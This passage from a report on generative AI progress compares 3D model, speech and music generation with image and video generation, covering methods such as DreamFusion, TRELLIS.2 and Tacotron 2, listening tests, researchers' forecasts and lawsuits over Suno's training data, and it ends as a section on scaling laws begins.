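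Sceptics argue that making a film requires abilities that making a short clip does not. After OpenAI previewed Sora in 2024, a trader who had bet heavily against Alexander's question wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the pictures were very good but the world they showed was inconsistent. Characters' clothes and hair changed even in simple scenes, and he expected this to get far worse with several characters to tell apart. Two years later, an AI-run trading account put the chance at 12% to 15%. It said that better clips would not solve the separate problems of telling a coherent story, developing characters, directing and acting.

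FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, also thinks success by 2028 is very unlikely, because one system would have to meet every requirement at once without human selection. It thinks the best chance is a system like the hobbyist's, built by a major laboratory and shown privately, which Alexander's terms would allow. But it expects companies to earn more from tools for film-makers than from a tool that makes films at the push of a button.

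The consistency objection has lost some force since 2024, now that teams can keep characters recognisable for 90 minutes. The objections about story and acting have weakened less, but story and acting are separate problems. Planning a film is mainly a task for the language model. Rewriting prompts with a language model made image generators much better at following instructions, so planning could also improve without any change in the video generator. The hobbyist expects the timing and memory problems to disappear by the end of 2027.

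Some evidence suggests that the director matters as much as the clips. One viewer of the hobbyist's film much preferred a series of 20-minute anime episodes that one person had made with Seedance 2.0 and edited by hand. But Seedance is also a better and more expensive generator than the Veo versions used in the film, and the episodes follow an existing manga, so the directing may not explain the whole difference. Acting is less likely to improve through planning alone, because a language model can write a prompt for a look of suppressed grief, but the video generator still has to produce it.

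## 3D models: progress with little native data

A film-maker can use a generated clip as soon as it looks right, but a generated 3D chair has to look right from every side, and a game developer must also be able to light it, edit it and stop characters from walking through it. Developers of 3D generators achieved a convincing appearance fairly quickly by borrowing from image models. Clean, editable structure took years longer because pictures contain very little information about it.

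### What makes a 3D asset usable

Studios usually store an object as a mesh, a set of points joined by edges into flat faces with three or four sides. The way the faces connect is the mesh's topology. A cube made of 12 triangles can look identical in every picture to one made of 12,000, but the second takes more work to edit and more computation to draw.

*From Visual Synthesis to Interactive Worlds* (Wu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) lists six things an asset needs for a developer to use it in a game engine such as Unreal or Unity without repairing it.

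| Requirement | What it involves | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean topology | A closed surface with rows of faces that follow the form | An elbow creases when it bends |
| UV map | A flat layout of the unfolded surface, without overlaps, for painting on | Paint on one part also appears on another |
| Separate materials | Maps of colour, roughness and metal, free of lighting | A painted highlight stays put when the lamp moves |
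| Rig | A skeleton, and weights that link it to the surface | Animators can't move the character |
| Editability | Independent access to shape, materials and skeleton | Changing a sleeve means generating the whole figure again |
| Physics data | A collision shape, mass and friction | Players walk through the chair |

A 3D model of a background vase doesn't need a skeleton, and a model for 3D printing needs neither a skeleton nor a UV map. But printing software has to distinguish the inside of the model from the outside, so a hole that nobody would notice in a game can ruin a print.

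Meshes are awkward for neural networks because each one has a different number of points and connections, so many generators produce a more regular representation that a program then converts into a mesh. A point cloud has positions but no surface between them. A voxel grid divides space into small cubes, and doubling its resolution requires eight times as many. An implicit surface is the set of points where a function equals zero. A neural radiance field, or NeRF, gives the colour and density at every point in space, and Gaussian splatting builds an object from soft coloured blobs. Radiance fields and blobs can produce very realistic pictures, but they have no definite surface for a character to stand on.

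Converting a grid into a mesh adds faults of its own. Marching Cubes, the standard algorithm for this, places small triangles wherever the surface crosses a cell. On a grid with 384 cells per side, it turns a sphere that fills the grid into more than a million triangles. *AssetGen* (2026), which presents a generator for practical use, sets a target of 23,000 polygons per object in its tests.

Zawar and Kim (2026), in *Is This 3D Asset Usable?*, found that checking appearance alone missed many bad 3D assets. 3D researchers sorted 1,234 assets from an online collection into good and bad. A classifier that saw only normal coloured views caught 66% of the bad ones. The same kind of classifier caught 86% when it saw views with the mesh edges and the seams of the UV map drawn on. The researchers could also see these extra views when sorting, which may have favoured the second classifier, and the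 assets came from a collection rather than a generator.

### Using an image model as a critic

In 2021, about a year after diffusion first worked well for images, Luo and Hu used it to generate 3D point clouds. But in 2022 there was still no large collection of captioned 3D objects to train on, and no efficient network for removing noise from 3D data. *DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) needed neither. It used Google's image generator, Imagen, to evaluate pictures of a 3D scene, and changed the scene until the pictures improved.

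The scene is a NeRF. To render a picture of it, the program follows a line from the camera through each pixel and adds up the colours along the way. The NeRF starts with random settings, and for each caption the program repeats four steps 15,000 times:

1. Choose a random camera position and light.
2. Render the scene as a picture of 64 by 64 pixels.
3. Add a known amount of noise to the picture and run Imagen to estimate that noise, given the caption and a note such as "back view".
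4. Adjust the scene according to the difference between the estimated and the added noise.

The last step follows the gradient of what Poole and colleagues call the score distillation loss:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SDS}} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\, w(t)\,\big(\hat{\epsilon}(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta} \right]$$

$\theta$ stands for the settings of the scene and $x$ for the rendered picture. The added noise is $\epsilon$, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is Imagen's estimate of it from the noisy picture $z_t$, the caption $y$ and the noise level $t$. The weight $w(t)$ sets how much each noise level counts. If the picture already resembles what Imagen would generate for the caption, the estimate is close to the added noise on average, and the scene hardly changes. If a squirrel in the picture is missing its tail, the estimate differs from the added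 noise where the tail should be. The final factor, $\partial x/\partial\theta$, converts that difference in pixels into a change in the 3D scene, while Imagen stays the same.

One object took about an hour and a half on a machine with four of Google's AI chips. Each chip rendered its own view at every step, so Imagen processed about 60,000 pictures per object.

Poole and colleagues scored the results by testing whether CLIP could match a rendered view to the correct caption out of 153. They repeated the test with the colour removed, so that the match depended only on shape.

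| | With colour | Shape only |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 77.1% | |
| Dream Fields, an earlier method, with an improved 3D representation | 78.6% | 1.3% |
| DreamFusion | 75.1% | 42.5% |

Dream Fields did slightly better than real photographs in colour but little better than chance on shape. It had an unfair advantage in the colour test because it trains with CLIP, which was also used for scoring, so the result shows that a method can do well on a test of pictures without producing the object. DreamFusion did much better on shape, scoring 58.5% without colour and 79.7% with it when a larger version of CLIP was used.

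DreamFusion's remaining faults also came from judging one picture at a time. A bulldog's face is its most typical view, so without the notes about direction the method produced a dog with several faces. Yet that version scored highest on plain coloured renders. Sometimes the method painted the whole scene on a flat surface. The objects also lacked fine detail because Imagen worked with only tiny pictures. Two months later, *Magic3D* (2022) added a second stage that extracted a mesh from the rough scene and refined it with a high-resolution image model.

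### Predicting the shape from one picture

*LRM* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) replaced the long optimisation with a single run of a trained network, called a Large Reconstruction Model. DINO, a network trained on unlabelled images, turns a single picture into features, and a transformer turns these into three flat grids, one perpendicular to each axis of space. To find the colour and density at any point, the program looks up the point's position on each grid and passes the three entries through a small network. The result is again a NeRF, from which Marching Cubes extracts a mesh. The whole process takes under five seconds on one A100 chip.

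During training, the program rendered each predicted object from the original viewpoint and three others, compared the renders with the true views, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference. Hong and colleagues trained the network on 730,648 3D assets and 220,219 videos of real objects. Training took three days on 128 A100 chips. That is about 9,200 chip-hours, roughly a sixteenth of what the first Stable Diffusion needed.

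Four months later, *TripoSR* (Tochilkin, Pankratz and colleagues, 2024) cut the time to under half a second with an improved version of the same design. The time per object had fallen about 10,000-fold in the 18 months since DreamFusion, though on different hardware. Image generators have no comparable speedup on record, but most of this one came from a change of method that 3D developers could make only once.

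The back of the object remained a problem, because a picture of a mug from the front doesn't show whether there is a handle behind it. LRM always gives the same answer for the same picture, so its prediction with the smallest average error is a blend of the possibilities, which is probably why hidden sides came out blurry. A diffusion model can choose one possibility and draw it sharply. Any plausible back will do for an imaginary prop, but *Cross-Platform Benchmark of Neural 3D Reconstruction for Autonomous Laboratory Robots* (2026) points out that when a robot has to pick up a real object, an invented part may not match it, so the grip may fail. The paper suggests taking more pictures from other angles.

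Some developers generated those extra pictures too. Zero-1-to-3 is a version of Stable Diffusion that redraws an object from a requested angle. SV3D does the same with a video generator, since the views from a camera circling an object form a video. 3D developers therefore benefited from progress in both image and video generation.

### Ten million objects, billions of pictures

LRM's training set was large for 3D but tiny compared with image datasets. *Objaverse-XL* (Deitke, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the largest 3D collection of the time, has 10.2 million objects gathered from public websites. That is about 13 times as many as its predecessor and 200 times as many as ShapeNet, the usual collection before that. LAION-5B lists about 570 times as many pictures as Objaverse-XL has objects.

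Counting objects exaggerates the shortage in one way, because a program can render each object from any number of angles. Deitke and colleagues made more than 100 million pictures from their collection. But extra views of the same chair provide less information about chairs in general than views of different chairs.

The shortage is also worse than the count suggests in other ways. About 3.5 million of the objects came from Thingiverse, a site for 3D printing, and most of these have no colours, so the team assigned colours at random. Another 5.5 million came from the code-sharing site GitHub, where the only description is often the file name. Polycam is a phone-scanning app, and 38% of the pictures rendered from its scans were bad, often because nobody had scanned the back or underside of the object. Only about 438,000 objects, or 4%, had a skeleton for animation.

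More and better data still helped. Deitke and colleagues trained networks to predict new views of an object, and the predictions kept improving as the training set grew from a thousand objects to ten million. Further training on a high-quality subset reduced the perceptual error (a measure of visible difference from the true view) from 0.088 to 0.075.

Generators have much less data from which to learn the requirements that make an asset usable. Wu and colleagues found no large dataset with labels for good topology. The two object collections they credit with complete material maps contain about 9,000 objects in total, less than a thousandth as many as Objaverse-XL. Training on downloaded objects therefore gives a generator many examples of what a chair looks like, but few that are labeled as well built.

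### Diffusion trained on 3D assets

A 3D grid with 1,024 cells per side has over a billion cells, about a thousand times the number of pixels in a square image of the same width. But most cells are empty or deep inside the object, so a generator can save most of the computation by storing only the cells near the surface.

Microsoft's TRELLIS works this way. According to *WorldGrow* (2025), which builds on it, the first version encoded an object by rendering it from many angles and running DINOv2, a successor to DINO, on the pictures. It then projected the resulting features onto the occupied cells and averaged them, and an encoder compressed the result into a latent form. To generate a new object, one network predicts which cells are occupied, and a second fills them with latent features by removing noise. A decoder turns these into a mesh, a radiance field or Gaussian blobs.

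*Native and Compact Structured Latents for 3D Generation* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presented the successor, TRELLIS.2, which reads the mesh directly. For each occupied cell, it stores where the surface lies and which edges of the cell it crosses, along with colour, metal, roughness and opacity. Its encoder compresses an object on the 1,024-cell grid into about 9,600 tokens. That is less than three times what a typical video model uses for one 720p picture, and less than a twentieth of what it uses for a ten-second clip. Computation is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle for single objects, though it is for long videos.

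| Method | Date | How it produces the shape | Time per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamFusion | September 2022 | Optimisation with an image model as critic | 1.5 hours |
| LRM | November 2023 | Direct prediction | under 5 seconds |
| TripoSR | March 2024 | Direct prediction | under 0.5 seconds |
| TRELLIS.2, 512 cells per side | December 2025 | Diffusion-type model trained on 3D assets | 3 seconds |
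| TRELLIS.2, 1,024 cells per side | December 2025 | Same | 17 seconds |
| TRELLIS.2, 1,536 cells per side | December 2025 | Same | 60 seconds |

The times for TRELLIS.2 are for an H100, a newer chip than the A100. Since 2024, developers have evidently used some of the gain in speed to produce finer detail. A trend fitted to generation time alone would make 3D generation appear to have gotten worse.

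Tencent's Hunyuan3D generates the shape first and the texture afterwards. In the common form of this two-stage design, an image diffusion model generates several textured views of the shape, and a program projects them onto its surface. This takes advantage of image models' abilities, but Xiang and colleagues note that the views are often inconsistent with each other. TRELLIS.2 avoids the problem by generating the materials in 3D.

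### Where borrowing stopped helping

Each new design relied less on image models. DreamFusion got all its information about shape from an image generator. LRM took only an encoder from an image model and learned shape from 3D objects and videos. TRELLIS.2 dropped image features from its encoding of objects, but it still starts from a picture, which an image generator can supply.

Xiang and colleagues attribute the first TRELLIS's trouble with complex structures and materials to its use of image features and its training on renders alone. Pictures taken from outside a closed car don't show its engine. They also mix an object's colour with the light falling on it, so a generator that learns from them can reproduce a reflection as white paint. TRELLIS.2 still uses renders in the last stage of training its encoder, but some of the virtual cameras cut through the surface to show the interior.

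Even a perfect picture helps little with topology, since a well-built mesh and a badly built one can look the same. The most useful methods for topology came from language models. Researchers write a mesh as a sequence of tokens and generate it autoregressively, one token at a time. Wu and colleagues report that this approach dominates research on generating topology, because adding noise to a list of connections easily destroys the mesh. Some teams then train the network further on preferences between good and bad meshes, as is also done with language models. The resulting meshes are tidier, but they typically lack UV maps, separate materials and skeletons.

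Past progress in image generation is therefore a reasonable guide to how quickly 3D objects would come to look good, since much of the improvement came from image models. It is of little use for predicting progress in topology, which had no counterpart in images and required other methods that came later.

### What generators could do by the end of 2026

There is little independent evidence about how usable generated 3D models are. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues, one of whom works for Tencent, described a persistent gap between generated objects and game-ready assets. People still had to rebuild the topology, lay out the UV map, prepare the materials and add the skeleton. There was no standard test for any of this. The usual scores, such as FID, came from image research and measure only appearance.

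A columnist for the Japanese technology site ASCII.jp came to a similar view from practical use, writing in January 2026 that the generators were useful for selected purposes but not yet good enough for everything (*3Dモデル生成AIのレベルが上がった 画像→3Dキャラ→動画化が現実的に*). The columnist wanted 3D models for games and rated Tencent's generator clearly the best, because its objects suffered least when limited to 500,000 or 50,000 polygons. On a site where people vote between two objects made from the same picture, Tencent's version 3.1 was second, narrowly behind YVO3D 2.0. One person's opinion can't settle which generator is better, but it suggests that a vote on appearance and a practical test may produce different winners.

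In May, *AssetGen* introduced a set of 101 objects that technical artists had chosen and reviewed. Each generator received one picture of an object and had to reproduce it. To measure faithfulness, a language model answered yes-or-no questions about nine views of the result, and CLIP compared these views with the original. The paper concluded that its own system's geometry was not uniformly better than its competitors', and that the system's main advantages were speed and faithful appearance. This admission is fairly credible because the developers were testing their own product.

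General language models can now also make 3D models by operating 3D software. 量子位's *GPT-6要“吃掉”3D公司？* (2026) shows GPT-6 Astra using the modelling program Blender to build a house that a user could import into Unreal and walk through. But when the Chinese site gave Astra and the specialised generator Meshy the same picture of a swordsman, Meshy reproduced the strands of hair and the leaf pattern on the shield, while Astra produced a cartoonish figure with hair like a helmet. This is a single example, but Astra's drawings in code were also less attractive than image generators' pictures. Meshy claims that its annual recurring revenue grew from $1 million to $100 million in under two years. If so, many customers find generated objects useful, whether or not they still have to repair them.

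The strongest claims about usability come from the companies that sell the tools. In March Tripo AI (2026) admitted that generated assets often needed extensive manual cleanup, and claimed that its new model, P1.0, could make "production-ready" objects with few polygons in as little as two seconds. In September it released P2.0, which it says directly generates meshes of up to 25,000 four-sided faces and lets users regenerate one region without changing the rest. Artists prefer four-sided faces for characters because rows of them can follow the muscles and joints. Tripo AI says earlier AI systems produced such meshes "only through slow, unstable retopology", meaning that a program had to rebuild the mesh afterwards. The company seems to have raised its standard for "production-ready" within six months. It also calls P2.0's four-sided meshes an industry first, but this can be true only of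 commercial products, because Wu and colleagues had already described QuadGPT, a research model that makes them.

Tencent followed on 27 November with Hy3D 3.6. TechNode's *Tencent launches Hy3D 3.6 for professional 3D asset generation* (2026) reports finer geometry and better materials, but gives no independent measurement. Meshy and VAST, Tripo AI's parent company, released new models at about the same time, and ByteDance released Seed3D 3.0 on 2 December. Yet 钛媒体's *AI 3D，等一个Seedance时刻*, an overview published two days later, describes the field as still looking for its breakthrough.

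Picking the best of several attempts takes longer with 3D models than with pictures, because someone has to rotate the object, inspect the mesh and perhaps import it into an engine. Software could do part of the checking. Zawar and Kim's best classifier accepted 84% of good assets and 12% of bad ones. If a generator made a usable asset one time in ten, and the classifier worked equally well on generated objects, about 45% of the assets it accepted would be usable. That would save a lot of time, but a person would still have to check the accepted assets.

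### How far 3D runs behind images

The lag depends mostly on what counts as success.

| Milestone | Images | 3D models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks right: recognisable objects from free text | DALL·E, January 2021, or DALL·E 2, April 2022 | DreamFusion, September 2022 | 5 to 20 months |
| Usable without repair | About 2023 | September 2026, if Tripo AI's claims hold | About 3 years or more |

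The standard in the first row is low. DreamFusion's objects matched their captions nearly as often as photographs did, but they were too smooth and short of detail to be mistaken for photographs. TRELLIS.2 is a better marker for a stricter standard, such as fine detail on all sides and materials that respond correctly to light. Image generators reached photorealism in 2023, so the lag would be two to three years, though the evidence for TRELLIS.2's quality comes mainly from its developers.

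For images, the second row uses the same date as photorealism, because a picture that looks right is normally finished. The 3D date, September 2026, could be too late, because simple props may have met the standard earlier, or too early, because no independent test has confirmed that P2.0's meshes need no repair. If they do need repair, the lag is still growing.

In 2023 a forecaster could have applied video's early lag of 22 months and expected usable 3D assets by 2025. That would have been about right for attractive objects but too early for usable ones, since Wu and colleagues still found manual repair necessary in April 2026. Characters will probably take longer than props because they need a skeleton and a surface that bends well, and Wu and colleagues found no large public dataset that combines clean body meshes, moving clothes, facial expressions and described movements.

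## Speech and music: two kinds of sound at different speeds

Speech and music are both audio, and developers generate them with similar networks, but synthetic speech seems to have come close to human quality years earlier, which suggests that the method alone does not determine the pace of progress. In 2017 listeners already scored synthetic speech almost as high as a professional speaker's recordings, while the best evidence that people struggle to recognise generated songs dates from 2025.

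### From air pressure to tokens

Speech generators typically produce 24,000 air-pressure values a second, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* by the Edinburgh speech researcher Simon King (2026). CDs use 44,100 a second for each of two channels. DeepMind's WaveNet (2016) generated its values one at a time, which made the first version far too slow for commercial use.

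Later speech systems split the work between two networks. The first predicts a mel spectrogram, a chart of the energy in each frequency band at each moment, with the bands spaced roughly as the ear separates them. The second, a neural vocoder, turns the chart into a waveform.

Many newer systems use audio tokens instead. An encoder compresses a short slice of sound into a vector $z$, and the program then describes $z$ with entries from a series of lists. From each list $k$ it picks the entry $q_k$ closest to the error $r_{k-1}$ that the earlier picks have left:

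$$r_0 = z, \qquad r_k = r_{k-1} - q_k, \qquad \hat{z} = \sum_k q_k$$

The first entry gives a rough version of the sound, and the later ones correct it. A decoder turns the sum $\hat{z}$ back into a waveform. Google's music generator MusicLM (2023) splits each second of sound into 50 slices and encodes each slice with one entry from each of 12 lists, so each second becomes 600 tokens. Each list has 1,024 entries, so 12,288 stored vectors can represent $1{,}024^{12}$ different slices.

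| | Ten seconds of speech | Four-minute song |
|---|---|---|
| Values at 24,000 a second, one channel | 240,000 | 5.8 million |
| Tokens at 600 a second | 6,000 | 144,000 |
| Comparisons per layer with full attention | 36 million | 20.7 billion |

The song is 24 times as long but needs 576 times as many comparisons. It still has fewer tokens than a typical ten-second video clip, which has about 216,000, so computation is probably a smaller obstacle for music than for video.

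Songs are also harder because the last chorus has to match one from three minutes earlier, and the singer has to stay in time with the instruments throughout. A spoken sentence lasts only seconds, and the text supplies its words. But listeners have heard speech all their lives, so they notice small faults in it.

### Speech almost matches recordings

Speech synthesis was a mature technology long before neural networks became the standard method. From the 1990s, telephone systems used unit selection, which joins fragments from tens of hours of one speaker's recordings. In the Blizzard Challenge, a regular comparison of speech systems, the most natural voices came from a hybrid form of unit selection for nearly a decade from 2008.

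In the usual listening test, people score short samples from 1 to 5, and the average is called the mean opinion score. In the tests for *WaveNet* (2016), the best earlier system scored 0.69 points below natural speech in American English, and WaveNet cut the gap to 0.34. In Mandarin the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.13.

Fifteen months later, Google presented Tacotron 2 in *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (2017). The system predicts a spectrogram from text and uses a modified WaveNet to turn it into audio. Raters scored its speech 4.53, against 4.58 for professional recordings, and slightly preferred the recordings in direct comparisons. On news headlines, which differed from its training text, the system scored only 4.15.

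King warns against comparing scores from separate tests, because listeners judge each sample partly against the others they hear. The drop from 0.69 to 0.05 in 15 months may therefore not reflect a real narrowing of the gap. For example, in *WaveGlow* (2018), a year after Tacotron 2, raters gave WaveNet 3.89 and real recordings 4.27, so the gap was back up to 0.39.

The Blizzard Challenge avoids this by putting all the systems in one test. In 2019, speech experts rated one system as natural as the recorded Chinese speaker, but other groups of listeners did not. In 2020, four systems were as easy to understand as recordings.

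Part of the improvement came from handling ambiguity differently. A speaker can stress any of the three words in "I like apples", but the text doesn't mark which. Older networks averaged the possibilities, which flattened the intonation, much as averaging blurs the hidden sides of 3D objects. Generative models pick one, so their output varies between attempts and occasionally goes wrong.

Newer systems can also imitate a voice from a short sample, but they imitate some people better than others. In *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (2026), a study of queer and transgender voices, listeners rated how closely six such systems matched the original speaker. Average ratings for one group of speakers ranged from 39.9 to 74.7. Five of the six systems did significantly better with one group than with the other, but not always the same group.

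Some newer systems are worse at reading text than older products. King reports that many of them skip the careful text analysis that older products did, which can lead to errors such as reading "Wed 1st" as "wed first". These errors would not show up in a score that measures only naturalness.

### Songs take longer

OpenAI's Jukebox (April 2020) was trained on 1.2 million songs and generated singing and accompaniment together as raw audio. One minute of music took about nine hours to generate. Its top-level network had a context of only about 24 seconds, so it could not repeat a chorus from a minute earlier. Its output had recognisable styles and some intelligible words, but also a lot of noise and little overall structure.

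MusicLM, from January 2023, first generates 25 tokens for each second of music to capture melody and rhythm, then uses them to generate the 600 that describe the sound. In the first stage, a four-minute song is only 6,000 tokens long. In Google's own test, raters still chose real recordings more often than MusicLM's clips when asked which better matched a written description.

Suno (2023) and Udio (2024) turned this research into products that generate whole songs, including lyrics and vocals. Suno's maximum song length grew from two minutes in March 2024 (version 3) to eight minutes in May 2025 (version 4.5). By comparison, single video clips from public tools got only 50% longer in 20 months.

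Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, tested whether people could recognise AI-generated songs. They paired Suno songs that users had posted on Reddit with songs by independent artists from a collection that predates Suno. In June and July 2025, 308 people heard four pairs each. When listeners picked one song as the generated one, they were right 53% of the time for random pairs, no better than chance, and 66% of the time for pairs that sounded alike, or 75% if those songs had lyrics.

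The higher figures are probably the better guide to how detectable the songs still are. With two very different songs, a listener can't easily tell whether an odd voice is style or a sign of AI. The random pairs also drew on only five Suno songs, so the 53% could change a lot with another five. The test compared Suno with little-known musicians, not with the best commercial productions.

*Melody or Machine* (2025) ranked songs by asking listeners which of two sounded more realistic. Songs from Udio and from another generator, Riffusion, ranked above human ones. The researchers' own set of Udio songs scored 1093 and Udio songs from an existing collection scored 887, so listeners should choose a song from the first set over one from the second about 77% of the time. The gap may partly reflect better models and partly how the researchers made and chose their songs. Figueiredo and colleagues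 also describe an earlier study in which listeners generally preferred AI songs to closely matched ones by independent artists. But that study measured preference, not realism, and people can like a song they recognise as artificial.

### Speech did not follow images

Tacotron 2 appeared a year before StyleGAN produced convincing portraits. The two are fairly comparable because each handled a narrow subject in good conditions. Tacotron 2 imitated one trained speaker reading aloud in a studio, and StyleGAN generated well-lit, aligned faces. On broader tasks, speech and images were roughly level. Pictures of almost any subject became photorealistic in 2023, around the time that speech generators became able to imitate a stranger's voice from a few seconds of sound.

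So other modalities do not always follow images, even though their methods often came from image research. DeepMind adapted WaveNet from PixelCNN, an image generator it had published a few months earlier, and King credits image generation with the diffusion methods that some speech systems now use to produce spectrograms. But speech developers who borrowed from image research had an easier target, decades of experience with it, clean recordings, and customers who already used synthetic voices.

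Music generation started before text-to-image generation but became realistic later. Jukebox came out nine months before DALL·E, but the best listening tests date from two years after images became photorealistic. The lag may be shorter than two years, because Figueiredo and colleagues collected songs from as early as July 2023.

Speech took 15 months to get from WaveNet to scores close to those of recordings, while music took about five years to get from Jukebox to songs that listeners often failed to recognise as AI-generated. This comparison makes progress in speech look faster than it was, because WaveNet could build on decades of work on synthetic voices. Still, the two modalities reached this stage more than seven years apart, even though they can share a codec and a type of generator.

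### What researchers expected of music

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months before WaveNet, and asked when AI would reach various milestones (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). According to AI Impacts' *Automation of music production*, two of the milestones were about songs. One was to compose a song good enough to reach the US Top 40 and deliver it as finished audio. The other was to produce a song that experienced listeners could not distinguish from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift.

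| Survey | Top 40 song | Song in a given artist's style |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, asked for the chance by a given year | 27.5% by 2026, 50% by 2036 | 60% by 2026, 75% by 2036 |
| 2016, asked for the year of a given chance | 50% by 2026 | 50% by 2026 |
| 2019, people who also answered in 2016 | 50% by 2032 | |
| 2023 | | at least 50% by 2028 |

Changing only the question's wording moved the Top 40 date by ten years. The 2019 survey helps little because only five people answered that question in both years, and they gave 2032 each time. The full report, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), describes the later respondents as apparently more optimistic about a Top 40 song, but the difference between the two surveys was not statistically significant. The 2023 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed 2,778 researchers.

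Ten years after the first survey, it is still hard to say whether AI has reached either milestone. Music publishers claimed in a lawsuit that AI songs were topping Billboard charts, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics*, but the publishers had an interest in saying so. In November 2025, a song by the AI act Breaking Rust topped the country downloads chart, one of many Billboard charts, but that takes far fewer sales than reaching the main Top 40. However, the survey asked only for a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and a song's chart position also depends on promotion and the singer's fame.

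The Taylor Swift milestone requires a blind test against a specific artist's new songs. Figueiredo and colleagues tested against unknown artists, so their test can't substitute for it. The 60% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.16 if AI had reached the milestone by mid-2026, and 0.36 if it had not.

The surveys also asked when a computer would read a text aloud so well that an expert couldn't tell it from a voice actor. The eight people who answered in both 2016 and 2019 put the date by which this was 50% likely between 2026 and 2030. They correctly expected speech to come before a hit song. But given the near-human scores of 2017, even their 2019 answers look late for ordinary reading, though less so for acting.

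### Who owns the recordings

Speech companies could pay a voice actor to record what they needed, but music developers wanted the variety of existing songs. Universal, Sony and Warner control a large share of the successful ones, and in June 2024 all three sued the music developers Suno and Udio for training on their recordings without permission. Suno argues that this was fair use, an exception in US copyright law.

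Mediasat's *Suno Unveils Music AI Models With Licensed Partners* (2026) reports that Udio reached licensing deals with Universal and Warner in 2025, and that Suno settled with Warner that November. Other cases continued, and on 31 July 2026 a Munich court ruled that Suno had infringed copyright by training on songs and by keeping retrievable copies in its model. Suno intends to appeal, according to Mondaq's *GEMA v. Suno*.

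On 9 September, Suno replaced all its earlier models with version 6. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that Suno trained the model from scratch and that its chief executive says it contains no data from Universal or Sony. The licensed music comes from Warner, BMG and Believe. Neither Suno nor Warner disclosed how many songs Warner supplied (VICE's *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music*). New tools let users make changes such as replacing one line of lyrics without regenerating the song.

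Nine days later, the press reported a second lawsuit from Universal and Sony. Suno had said that it also trained version 6 on users' creations and preferences. Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* reports that the labels consider this an indirect use of their music, because the earlier models that made those songs were trained on it. The labels list 60,202 recordings, so damages could reach $9 billion. On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause this case until there is a ruling on fair use in the first one, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

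So far, rights have clearly slowed the release of music generators, but there is little evidence that they have slowed the technology. Google kept MusicLM from the public for about four months, partly because some of its output resembled the training music. After its deal with Universal, Udio stopped users from downloading their songs, although its model could make them as well as before. Suno's songs became four times as long between March 2024 and May 2025, mostly after the first lawsuits. Investors still invested in Suno, which raised more than $400 million in June 2026 at a valuation of about $5.4 billion, according to Mediasat.

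Version 6 could be the first case of a slowdown in ability, if licensed music is worse training data than the millions of songs Suno had collected from the web. A blind comparison of the old and new versions on the same prompts could test this, but Suno has withdrawn the old models, so testers would have to rely on songs people saved before September. A court could also bar Suno from training on its earlier models' output, which would deprive it of that data as well as the recordings.

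The Taylor Swift milestone shows how a legal limit can distort a forecast about ability. Swift releases her music through Universal, so a version of Suno trained without Universal's recordings may fail to imitate her even if the same network could have learned to do so with them.

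## Scaling laws measured in several modalities

Synthetic speech came close to human quality years before generated music did, but speech developers had cleaner data, earlier customers and fewer lawsuits, so this history doesn't establish whether music is harder for a network to learn. Scaling-law experiments control for more of these differences. Researchers train the same type of network on several modalities, vary its size and the amount of data, and record how its prediction error falls. If every modality gained equally from extra computation, that would be good evidence for a common rate of progress.

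### The formula

An autoregressive network gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 2 nats means the network typically gave the right token a probability of $e^{-2}$, or about 14%.

The usual formula for this loss comes from DeepMind's *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), often known as the Chinchilla paper:

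$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since even a perfect model of English can't predict with certainty whether "I like" continues with "apples" or "trains". The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from limited data. These two terms add up to the reducible loss. The exponents set how quickly each term shrinks. Halving the size term takes four times as many parameters if $\alpha = 0.5$, and 7.7 times as many if $\alpha = 0.34$.

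Training takes about $C = 6ND$ operations. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out the corrections roughly triples the work. With a fixed budget, choosing $N$ therefore also fixes $D = C/(6N)$. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the algebra for the best choice. Substituting for $D$, the reducible loss is

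$$R = A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $N$ to zero gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}, \qquad N_{\mathrm{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\mathrm{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

With this best $N$, the size term $A/N^{\alpha}$ falls in proportion to $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$. The data term stays in a fixed ratio to it, so the whole reducible loss falls at the same rate:

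$$R \propto C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

The best split of a computing budget between parameters and data depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, while the speed of improvement depends on how large they are. Two modalities can therefore have the same best split but improve at different rates. If both exponents were 0.2 in one modality and 0.5 in another, both modalities would call for the same even split, but ten times the computation would leave 79% of the reducible loss in the first and 56% in the second.

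### Three sets of experiments

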